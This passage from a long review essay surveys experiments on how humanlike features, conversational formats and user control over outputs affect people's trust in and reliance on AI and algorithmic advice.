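The balance between the two routes may depend on the stakes. Su tested this with 227 people in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis at the University of Washington. They read about a woman who asked a chatbot about either a security warning on her account or wearing a mask on the bus. Her situation was risky in some versions and not in others. The chatbot replied either with a short list of precise steps or with similar steps in a supportive message that acknowledged her worries and asked about them. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place.

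The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, but the precise style did not significantly raise cognitive trust. Su then examined how each kind of trust related to willingness to follow the advice. The figures below are the changes in willingness, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point increase in trust.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 0.46 | 0.73 |
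| Affective trust | 0.29 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Feeling cared for was linked to greater willingness only when the stakes were low, while perceived competence mattered at both levels of risk. But Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk versions and a college student in the low-risk ones, so participants may have been responding to her age rather than to the risk. They were also imagining someone else's problem, and people may act differently when their own account or health is in danger.

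### A case for the affective route

Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky reached a different conclusion about which kind of trust matters more. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes their four experiments on hypothetical investment advice. In the first, 301 people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and choosing between a safer and a riskier fund. They then received advice from either their partner or an automated adviser to switch to the other fund. People were more willing to follow their partner's advice, and affective trust predicted this better than cognitive trust did.

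In the second experiment, some of the 298 participants received the advice from an automated adviser called Alex. They were as willing to follow Alex as other participants were to follow their partner, and more willing than those whose automated adviser had no name. Affective trust was again the main predictor.

This is a surprisingly large effect for a name, especially since calling a chatbot David had almost no effect in the experiment by Reani and colleagues. The difference may be because people who chatted with David could judge the chatbot by what it wrote, while people who read a short scenario about Alex knew little beyond the name. Asking about a romantic partner may also make care seem more important than in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Nobody in either experiment stood to lose real money.

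People's feelings about an AI may affect how they judge its security as well as its advice. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, argues that people who feel comfortable with a system think less about the technology behind it.

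A survey cannot establish this, since people who don't worry about security may enjoy their assistants more. But if Chen is right, experiments in which participants rate only the quality of an adviser's answers would miss part of the effect. A user could judge the advice carefully and still be too relaxed about giving the system private information.

So far, cognitive trust has been the more consistent predictor of reliance when people judge a chatbot by what it writes. This would help explain why there was little or no effect in the six-country experiment. If people follow advice mainly because the adviser seems competent, and a name or a friendly tone doesn't change how competent it seems, those features should have little effect on reliance. However, none of these researchers varied trust directly, so they have compared predictors of reliance without testing what causes it.

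### When the adviser appears to be a person

*Chatbots as decision aids* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) found that a supposed chatbot influenced people more than a supposed human did, the opposite of what we might expect if human-likeness increased reliance. In the study, 48 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness through a messaging app. Half dealt with a supposed chatbot called COCCO, which had a logo and a bot badge. The others dealt with Hugo, who had a smiling photograph and a researcher's profile. A human experimenter sent the messages for both.

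On half of the questions, the adviser was meant to contradict the participant's answer, whether or not that answer was right, and then let the participant change it. Participants changed 64% of these answers when COCCO contradicted them and 31% when Hugo did.

| What came with the contradiction | Answers changed with COCCO | Answers changed with Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 12.8% |
| A hint the adviser offered | 72.6% | 47% |
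| A hint the participant asked for | 83.3% | 50% |

(The last row includes only 12 cases with COCCO and six with Hugo.)

The gap was widest in relative terms when the adviser gave no reason. Participants may have assumed that machines are generally accurate, or that a quiz program would object only if it had the correct answer stored. Participants advised by Hugo also justified their answers in 75 messages, compared with four for COCCO, and people who defend an answer may become more attached to it.

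But the label was not the only difference, since COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo's wording was more varied. With only 24 people per group, a few unusually compliant participants could also have changed the percentages considerably. The experiment also does not show that humanlike features would reduce a chatbot's influence, because a chatbot with such features is different from an adviser people believe to be human.

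The preference for COCCO over Hugo also contrasts with the preference for a romantic partner over an automated adviser. A stranger on a messaging app has neither a partner's affection nor a machine's reputation for accuracy, so people can welcome "human" advice more or less depending on who gives it.

Customers' attitudes toward human and automated advisers differ more than their behavior does. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers could be skeptical of automated agents, but they chose and bought from them much as they did from humans. In *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer (2026) summarizes this research and also says that automated agents are at a disadvantage mainly in people's feelings and perceptions.

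### Faces and names on a panel of advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured how much people relied on AI advice in tasks with correct answers. Participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions. For each one, they answered, saw advice from three AIs and then answered again. Depending on the group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The AIs had photographs of faces, human names and a conversational style for 88 participants, and none of these for another 89.

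People in a separate check found the humanlike panel more human, but the panel's humanlike features had a small and not statistically significant effect on reliance. The first two rows below show how often participants who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer. The last two show how often participants kept a correct first answer when the majority was wrong.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
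|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, standard panel | 64% | 40% | 45% |
| Switched, humanlike panel | 63% | 41% | 52% |
| Kept a right answer, standard panel | 38% | 68% | 58% |
| Kept a right answer, humanlike panel | 43% | 74% | 56% |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly either. So these tasks showed no sign that faces and names made people more likely to accept bad advice, although the groups were too small (about 30 people per task) to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers recruited the people who saw the humanlike panel separately, after the main study, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

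Tsuchiya and Baba do report two benefits. People who saw the humanlike panel felt more in charge of their decisions in the income task and were more likely to think the AI could save them effort in the dating task. However, these were the only significant differences among 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two.

### The average effect

Meta-analyses are more favorable to humanlike design than most of these experiments. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The correlation was stronger for software agents than for physical robots, and stronger when people interacted remotely than in person. Xu (2023) found that humanlike cues in social robots had small positive effects overall,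 though changes to a robot's face or movements had medium to large effects.

A review of more recent work, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), gives a less positive picture. It covers 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, only five of them on anthropomorphism. In one of the five, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behavior. In another, humanlike explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. In a third, describing an adviser in human terms affected whether people accepted its advice only after the researchers took its perceived competence into account.

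The clearest positive result among the five came from people who already used a virtual assistant. Those who saw it as more human had more faith in its integrity. This is a correlation, like those that Cohn and Reani found, and it has the same weakness, since trust may affect how human an assistant seems.

The remaining experiment suggests that an average may not be very meaningful. People trusted a humanlike chatbot more when it was warm than when it was competent, and the reverse was true for a machinelike one. A designer who adds a human face without changing how the chatbot writes may therefore get a different result from one who changes both.

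How researchers measure trust may also explain part of the disagreement. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 relied entirely on what participants reported. A face or a pleasant voice may raise the trust people report without changing their decisions. Attitudes and choices also diverged in the research on customers.

The systems have also changed. In 2009, adding a face and a voice could make a silent web page resemble a sales assistant. A modern chatbot already converses fluently, even without a name. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, which left less room for praise and emojis to make a difference.

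Adding humanlike features to today's text chatbots probably has at most a small positive effect on stated trust, and an effect close to zero on behavior in the situations researchers have tested. Voice is the most likely exception. Cohn and colleagues found that it made identical answers seem more accurate to more than a thousand listeners, but they did not measure whether those listeners would have acted on the answers.

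## Is advice more believable when it comes in a conversation?

Giving a chatbot a name and an emoji may change little because the chatbot already holds a conversation. Someone who asks it about a persistent headache gets a reply to that question and can ask another. A web page may contain the same facts, but it can't respond to the reader's questions. Conversation might therefore affect what people believe more than the features designers add to the chatbot.

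Unlike a web page, a chatbot lets the user object or ask for more, and it tailors its reply to the question. The reply is fluent prose, often shows few sources, and saves the user from opening and comparing several pages. When people explain why they trust chatbots, they tend to mention the conversation itself. In a 2024 interview with Penn State, Sundar said that people liked being able to have a human conversation with ChatGPT, and that this increased their trust in it. They trusted Wikipedia, by contrast, because anyone could correct its mistakes.

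An experiment that compares a chatbot with a search engine changes all five things at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to keep the content the same and change the format, or keep the conversation and change what the chatbot says.

### The same text in different formats

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, in which British participants judged short answers to general-knowledge questions. Some read the answers on a static page that looked like Wikipedia. Others watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing them out, or a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them. The content was the same in each format. Half of the answers contained errors, including contradictions that a careful reader could notice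 without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

This experiment and a second one had 1,222 participants in total. They rated accurate answers as more credible than flawed ones, but in both experiments this gap was smaller for Alexa than for the static page. People who watched the typing chatbot were significantly worse at telling good answers from bad ones than readers of the static page in the second experiment, but not in the first. Removing the brand names for some participants in the second experiment made no difference.

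When asked about sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, but they found the same answer more credible when a conversational agent delivered it. A questionnaire about trust in ChatGPT would not have shown this difference.

Anderl and colleagues also looked for an explanation. In the first experiment, people felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when ChatGPT typed the answers (3.72 on a seven-point scale) than when they read the static page (2.49). They didn't report putting in less mental effort, which counts against the idea that they read the chatbot's answers less carefully. However, nobody typed a question or replied to an answer, so the experiments tested only the look and sound of a conversation. Anderl and colleagues expect real interaction to have a stronger effect.

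Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, made a similar comparison with 405 people in Poland, who read four short health texts and rated how credible each was from 1 to 5. Two texts were true. Of the two false ones, one recommended urine therapy and the other stated that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants saw the texts as images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

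| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

People found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article, but the format made no significant difference to how credible they found the true ones. The false texts' average rating in the ChatGPT format was still below the midpoint of 3, so people tended to doubt them. Frequent users of language models were no more or less likely to believe the texts in that format.

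People believed false claims even more readily in forum posts that seemed to come from a member of the public, so a belief that machines are objective can't be the whole explanation. But the formats differed in more than whether they were conversational. The forum post showed a username that suggested health expertise, for example, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. There were only two false texts, so the result may also depend on their particular claims.

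### More and less conversational chatbots

A more direct test is to have everyone use a chatbot but vary how conversational it is. Liao and Sundar (2026) did this with 477 people in *Chat but Verify*. Participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, as McVerry (2026) explains in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each person submitted one of several sample questions, and the assistant replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

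The researchers combined the two styles with four verification conditions, making eight versions in total:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which users had to click before they could continue

People who received more conversational replies were more likely to find the false information credible. A warning icon did not change this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and those people were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when doing so was optional.

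The icon's failure matters because many chatbots rely on a similar notice that their answers may contain mistakes. Users can see this notice without thinking about the answer, whereas a check gives them new information about whether the answer is right.

The people who chose to check may already have been suspicious, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. In a study of people who had both a chatbot and web search, Yazan (2026) found that whether users verified an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and not on properties of the answer. The required button avoids most of this problem because trusting users had to click it too. But developers may not want to add a required step after every answer, and users who see one every day may learn to click without reading.

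Every answer in the experiment was wrong, which limits what we can learn from it about trust calibration. A conversational style might make true claims more credible too, which would help users when the chatbot was right. Checking might also make people doubt correct answers more, depending on what the check reports.

It is also unclear why the conversational style worked. Liao and Sundar attribute the effect in their published abstract to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the tendency to think of the assistant as a mere machine. In their earlier conference abstract, which reports the same design and number of participants, they attribute it to a stronger sense of social presence. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that feels like company may also seem less mechanical. But the researchers varied only the style, so the experiment can't establish which perception matters.

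### Menus, forms, dashboards and search

Some chatbots take turns with users but have them choose from a menu at each step instead of describing a problem in their own words. Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, compared this design with a conversational chatbot that interpreted typed messages. In the study, 224 Australian school students (average age 16.8) used both chatbots while playing characters who needed help with problems such as cyberbullying. The conversational chatbot gave prewritten replies because the researchers didn't want to risk an unpredictable answer on a sensitive subject. Both chatbots suggested links to support services.

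| | Conversational | Menu-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Reported clicking a support link | 63% | 63% |
| Overall trust (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| User-friendliness (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| Chosen as more helpful | 58% | 42% |

The students trusted the two chatbots about equally. The menu-based one seemed slightly easier to use, and there was only weak evidence that students found the conversational one more helpful. Some liked putting the problem in their own words, while others said the menu helped them work out what the problem was.

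This suggests that letting people type freely does little for trust if the replies come from a fixed set. A modern language model might do better because it can write a reply for one person. But the students were acting out a role and only had to decide whether to follow a link to a support service, so their choices are little evidence of how people respond to wrong advice.

Researchers have found larger effects in financial advice. Hildebrand and Bergner (2021), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, studied automated advisers that recommend investment portfolios. People felt more affective trust in a conversational adviser than in a non-conversational one. They were also more willing to accept its recommendations, including portfolios that didn't fit their tolerance for risk, which is evidence of overreliance as well as trust.

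*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He et al., 2025) tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they can question it about its reasoning. The study compared a conversational assistant that explained an AI's predictions with a dashboard that displayed explanations. The assistant improved users' understanding and raised their trust, but both groups relied on the AI too much. A version that used a language model to hold richer conversations made overreliance worse. The researchers suggest that explanations in either format can make people feel they understand a system better than they do.

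Ordinary search gives users several sources to compare, while a language model usually gives them one answer. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people who used a language model finished research tasks faster than people who used a search engine. The language model users were about as accurate on routine questions, but they tended to follow the model when it was wrong. This comparison reflects the choice people face when they look something up, but it can't isolate the effect of conversation because the two groups saw different information as well as different formats.

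### Dialogue or tailored content?

If conversation can make false claims more credible, it might also help correct false beliefs. Researchers have compared how well chatbots and written text do this, which helps separate the effect of turn-taking from that of tailoring.

Just before the 2024 US presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it, in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. They showed 5,432 registered voters AI-written material about either election rumors or an unrelated subject, as an article or through a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script and drew its main arguments from the articles, but could also answer questions. Participants then read published articles promoting rumors about dead people on voter rolls or non-citizens voting, and rated their agreement with each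 rumor from 0 to 10.

Prebunking reduced agreement by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points at a follow-up survey after the election. Articles and chatbots worked about equally well. The estimated effect on trust in elections was larger for chatbots, but Linegar and colleagues consider the comparison too imprecise for a firm conclusion. Only 624 people received articles, compared with 4,808 who used a chatbot. The experiment could detect a large difference between formats, but a difference too small to detect could still be a substantial share of the total effect, which was only about a third of a point.

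Dialogue reduced belief in conspiracy theories much more than written text did in Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people within days of two events, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the first event and 1,042 with such beliefs about the second. Some discussed their belief with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of it, some read a list of 15 facts with citations, and some talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

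After the assassination attempt on Trump, the dialogue reduced belief by 5.60 points more than the list and 6.95 points more than the irrelevant conversation. After Kirk's death, the differences were 6.48 and 7.48 points. The list therefore seems to have reduced belief by only about one point more than the irrelevant conversation.

This doesn't establish that people need a dialogue. Everyone read the same list, while the chatbot responded to each person's own theory. The chatbot was also trying to persuade, and people spent about seven minutes with it on average. In the first experiment, 32 people dropped out during the debunking dialogue and none while reading the list. The researchers counted those who left as not having changed their beliefs, but under more pessimistic assumptions the experiment can't rule out that the dialogue had no advantage over the list.

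*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether a tailored message can change beliefs as much as a dialogue does. The researchers asked 903 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. One group then discussed it with a language model, and another received a single message the model had written in response to their particular belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after the dialogue and 11.8 after the single message, compared with 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else. After adjusting for initial beliefs, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. This suggests that most of the effect doesn't require a back-and-forth, although it may add something.

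In another experiment with 1,290 people, the same researchers kept the dialogue and changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

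Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective. It expressed about as much rapport as the standard version and used more stories and appeals to empathy, but these didn't make up for the missing arguments. The informing and shorter versions expressed much less rapport but were not detectably less effective. Trust in AI wasn't essential either. In a pooled analysis of three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved about 11 points more than the control group.

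These experiments suggest that tailored evidence matters more than back-and-forth conversation. The general fact list had little effect, while a single message written for the reader had most of the effect of a full dialogue. However, no experiment included all three formats, and people may hold a belief about last week's news differently from one they have had for years.

Research on political persuasion provides some evidence that dialogue has a larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either talked with a language model that argued for a position or read a 200-word message that the model had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to present far more than 200 words of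 argument. A fairer test of turn-taking would compare conversation with a tailored text that contains as many arguments.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liao and Sundar, who found that a conversational style made false claims more credible, possibly because their participants asked a question from a list and received one reply, so they had little to judge except its style. In the conspiracy experiments, people had their own reasons for believing a theory and received specific arguments against those reasons. These experiments could also have missed fairly large effects of style, since each comparison with the standard dialogue could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Style may still have an effect, though a smaller one than evidence.

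### Correcting and misleading

Tailored arguments can also mislead people. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI dialogues increased belief in established conspiracy theories. A user with no independent knowledge of a subject may find a specific false claim as convincing as a specific true one.

A chatbot can also mislead people while trying to correct them. In 34 conversations after Kirk's assassination, the debunking chatbot wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. These conversations were too few to change the overall results, but a participant who believed the chatbot would have gained a new false belief.

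Ordinary use of a chatbot may correct some misconceptions even when the chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, asked 149 American students to use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccines and climate change. Their misconceptions about flu vaccines fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, while those about climate change stayed at 2.20. The study had no comparison group, so reading a good web page might have done just as much, and answering the same questions twice could account for some of the change.

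*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Someone who has been helped by a chatbot may therefore be no better at noticing when it gives a wrong answer.

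## Why do people use an algorithm more when they can change its output?

People are usually more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have outcome control, meaning they can change its result directly. Very little control seems to be enough. Arguing with a chatbot doesn't give users this control because, even if the answer changes, the chatbot still writes it. Whether people's decisions improve depends on how good the algorithm is and how they use the control.

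### Forecasting students' test scores

The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). After reporting algorithm aversion in 2015, the three researchers wanted to know what would make people accept an algorithm they knew to be imperfect.

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast how well 20 real American high-school students had done on a standardized mathematics test. Each forecast was a percentile, so a forecast of 70 meant the student had done better than about 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic position, favorite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college.

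Participants could also use a statistical model. The researchers told them, truthfully, that analysts had built it from the records of thousands of students, that it used only the same nine facts, and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was no more than 5 percentiles. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, and an average error above 25 earned nothing. An average error of 17.5, the same as the model's, would earn $2.

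Before making any forecasts, participants in three of the four groups decided whether to base their bonus on the model or on their own judgment alone. The groups differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts if they chose it.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Override 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |

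The fourth group did not have to choose. They saw all the model's forecasts and could follow or ignore them as they liked.

People who could not change the model made larger errors and earned less than each of the other groups. They were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model. People who chose an adjustable model generally changed its forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.71 on average. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also reported that people who could override ten forecasts changed 8.54 on average, and that only 39% changed all ten.

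### How little control is enough?

A limit of 10 percentiles still gives people a fair amount of influence. In their next experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 816 online participants the same task with tighter limits. Of the people who could not change the model's output, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. The small differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance.

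Two percentiles is a very small adjustment in this task. If the model is wrong by 17 percentiles, the largest permitted correction still leaves an error of 15. People with this limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

Giving people control over the model's output raised its uptake by 21 to 24 percentage points online, compared with more than 40 in the laboratory. The effect was smaller online mainly because more people there accepted the model even when they couldn't change its output. The online participants were older and could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents, either of which might have made a difference. The researchers didn't test adjustment limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, so uptake might fall with less control or rise with more.

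### Staying with the model

People in these experiments decided whether to use the model before they had tried it. To test whether people would keep using it after trying it, Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third, two-round experiment with 818 online participants. In the first round, some had to accept the model's forecasts for ten students, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. Participants then rated their satisfaction, learned their average error, and chose a method for ten more students: the model alone, their own judgment alone, or the model with adjustments. Some participants could adjust the forecasts by only up to 10 percentiles, while others had no limit.

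Participants who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who could not. The limit of 10 made no detectable difference to satisfaction. After learning how large their errors had been, over 80% of people in every group still chose to use the model in some form, most often the adjustable version.

People who had been able to change the model's forecasts were also more willing to give up that ability. In the second round, 30% of them chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change it. Control may have improved their opinion of the model. The difference could also have arisen because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback that might have lowered their confidence in themselves.

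The limit had little effect on satisfaction but a clear effect on accuracy.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own judgment alone | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows was not significant. People chose their own methods, so differences between the rows may partly reflect who chose each method. However, the study randomly assigned which adjustable version each person could choose, and people offered the limited version made smaller errors overall. People who could change the forecasts freely moved them further from the model's, which usually made them less accurate.

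### Bicycles and share prices

Other researchers have found a similar increase in use with different tasks. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and the weather. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. The share of people who chose to use the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles.

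Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. The graphs made little difference. Of the participants who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. A small benefit is still possible, because the study was too small to reliably detect one. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on accuracy of the size they observed. They also showed the graphs only once, before participants knew they would have to decide whether to use the model.

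In the bicycle task, unlimited control did no detectable harm. The average error was 128.3 bicycles for people offered the fixed model, 109.5 with the limit of 50 and 100.0 with no limit, and the difference between the last two was not significant. This seems to conflict with the second-round results for test scores, but the comparison is different. Everyone with unlimited control saw the model's predictions, whereas about a quarter of the people offered the limited version turned the model down and never saw them, so the limit could not keep their estimates close to those of a good model.

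In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students in Germany forecast a share price over ten periods. When the algorithm's forecasts were fixed, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% when they could move its forecasts by up to €5, on a share worth about €100. Those who chose the adjustable algorithm moved its forecasts by only €2.11 on average. Their error of €13.52 was almost the same as the €13.40 of people who used the fixed algorithm, and well below the €18.28 of people who made their own forecasts.

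### Changing the method instead of the result

If people mainly want some influence, process control might work as well as outcome control, and it would prevent users from making bad corrections to the algorithm's results. Gubaydullina and colleagues tested this with a third group of students, who could choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, one of the four factors in its forecasts. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% in the group with no influence, but the difference was not significant.

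The researchers conclude that people want the final say over the result. Their evidence is weak, because each group had only 52 or 53 people and the difference between 69% with outcome control and 58% with process control is not statistically significant (p is about 0.25). Students also knew that sentiment affected the share price less than the other factors did, so they may have thought the choice mattered little.

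*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of control. The researchers repeated the outcome-control experiment with people from two online platforms and added versions in which users helped design the model. They could reproduce the original result only in part, and they drew attention to this problem. The effect of letting people change the output may therefore be less reliable than the bicycle and share-price experiments suggest.

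Process control also had mixed results. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose its training algorithm, the procedure by which it learns from data, but not when they could choose its inputs. The finding about inputs fits the weak result for market sentiment. Giving people both process and outcome control reduced algorithm aversion no more than giving them either one alone.

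Letting people choose the training algorithm helped, which counts against the idea that only the final say matters. It is less clear why choosing the algorithm helped when choosing the inputs did not. Most people have an opinion about whether a student's favorite subject predicts a test score, but few could say which training procedure would work best. Perhaps choosing the procedure feels like a bigger decision, or people who choose inputs start to notice what the model leaves out.

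Process control may have a further advantage for professional forecasters. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which users who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. According to the same review, people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst ones.

### What do people want control for?

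Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast, but not necessarily a lot. Two results support this. People were about as likely to use the algorithm whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, and two kinds of control worked no better than one. If so little control is enough, even a control that changed nothing might increase use. However, their conclusion describes the results more than it explains them, since it leaves open why people want control.

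People may want to be able to fix obvious errors. In the earlier draft of their paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people expect an algorithm to do better than a human on average but to miss exceptions, and that they dislike being unable to step in when a forecast looks wrong. For example, someone who thinks the model might place a gifted student at the 20th percentile would want to be able to correct it.

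The results fit this explanation poorly. An adjustment of 2 percentiles would barely correct the forecast for the gifted student, yet it attracted about as many people as an adjustment of 10. Being able to override ten forecasts completely protects against large errors much better than being able to adjust all 20 slightly, but it was no more popular. And people who had ten overrides used most of them instead of saving them for a few glaring mistakes. Insurance could still be part of the explanation if people never worked out how much their limit would let them correct, which is plausible because they chose before seeing any forecasts.

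Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may explain how people used the adjustable model's forecasts. It can't explain why they chose that model, since they had not yet seen its forecasts. In the laboratory experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely ended up an average of 8.18 percentiles away from them, compared with 18.66 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. Some of this closeness may have been good judgment, because the model forecast better than they did and they had reason to think so.

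People can also stay close to bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect help affected their judgments. A user who can correct an answer may therefore start from the wrong answer and not move far enough from it.

Another possible reason is that people value a forecast more when it is partly their own work. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue that researchers have often mistaken this sense of ownership for algorithm aversion, because people in the usual experiment work out a forecast and must then give it up in favor of the algorithm's. They instead gave practitioners two finished forecasts to draw on, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and found very little aversion to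 algorithms.

Their criticism does not quite fit the first two test-score experiments, in which people chose before making any forecasts and so had no forecasts of their own to give up. But those participants may have wanted the forecasts they were about to submit to be partly their own. Even a change of 2 percentiles would be enough for that, which could explain why the size of the limit on changes mattered so little.

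The effect also seems to have little to do with machines. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants forecasts from an algorithm and others forecasts from an ordinary earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the algorithm's from 46% to 69% and of the human's from 21% to 41%. The two increases were about the same size, so people seem to dislike committing to any imperfect adviser they can't correct.

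In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the test-score task but had them choose between estimates from the statistical model and estimates from another person, with no option to rely on themselves. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time even when they had to accept the estimates unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them.

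People were therefore quite willing to use a fixed algorithm when they did not have to choose it over their own judgment, and letting them adjust its estimates increased use much less than in the original experiments. The comparison is rough, because more than half of the Swiss participants studied at a technical university and the participants generally viewed algorithms favorably. The 7-point increase is also hard to interpret. People who could adjust the estimates knew that 40% of the time they would receive the source they had not chosen, so their choice had less effect than the choice of people who had to accept the estimates.

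Of these explanations, ownership and a general reluctance to commit fit the results best. Researchers could test ownership directly by asking people how far they regard the final forecasts as their own, and checking whether this feeling explains the effect of the limit.

### Control or better results?

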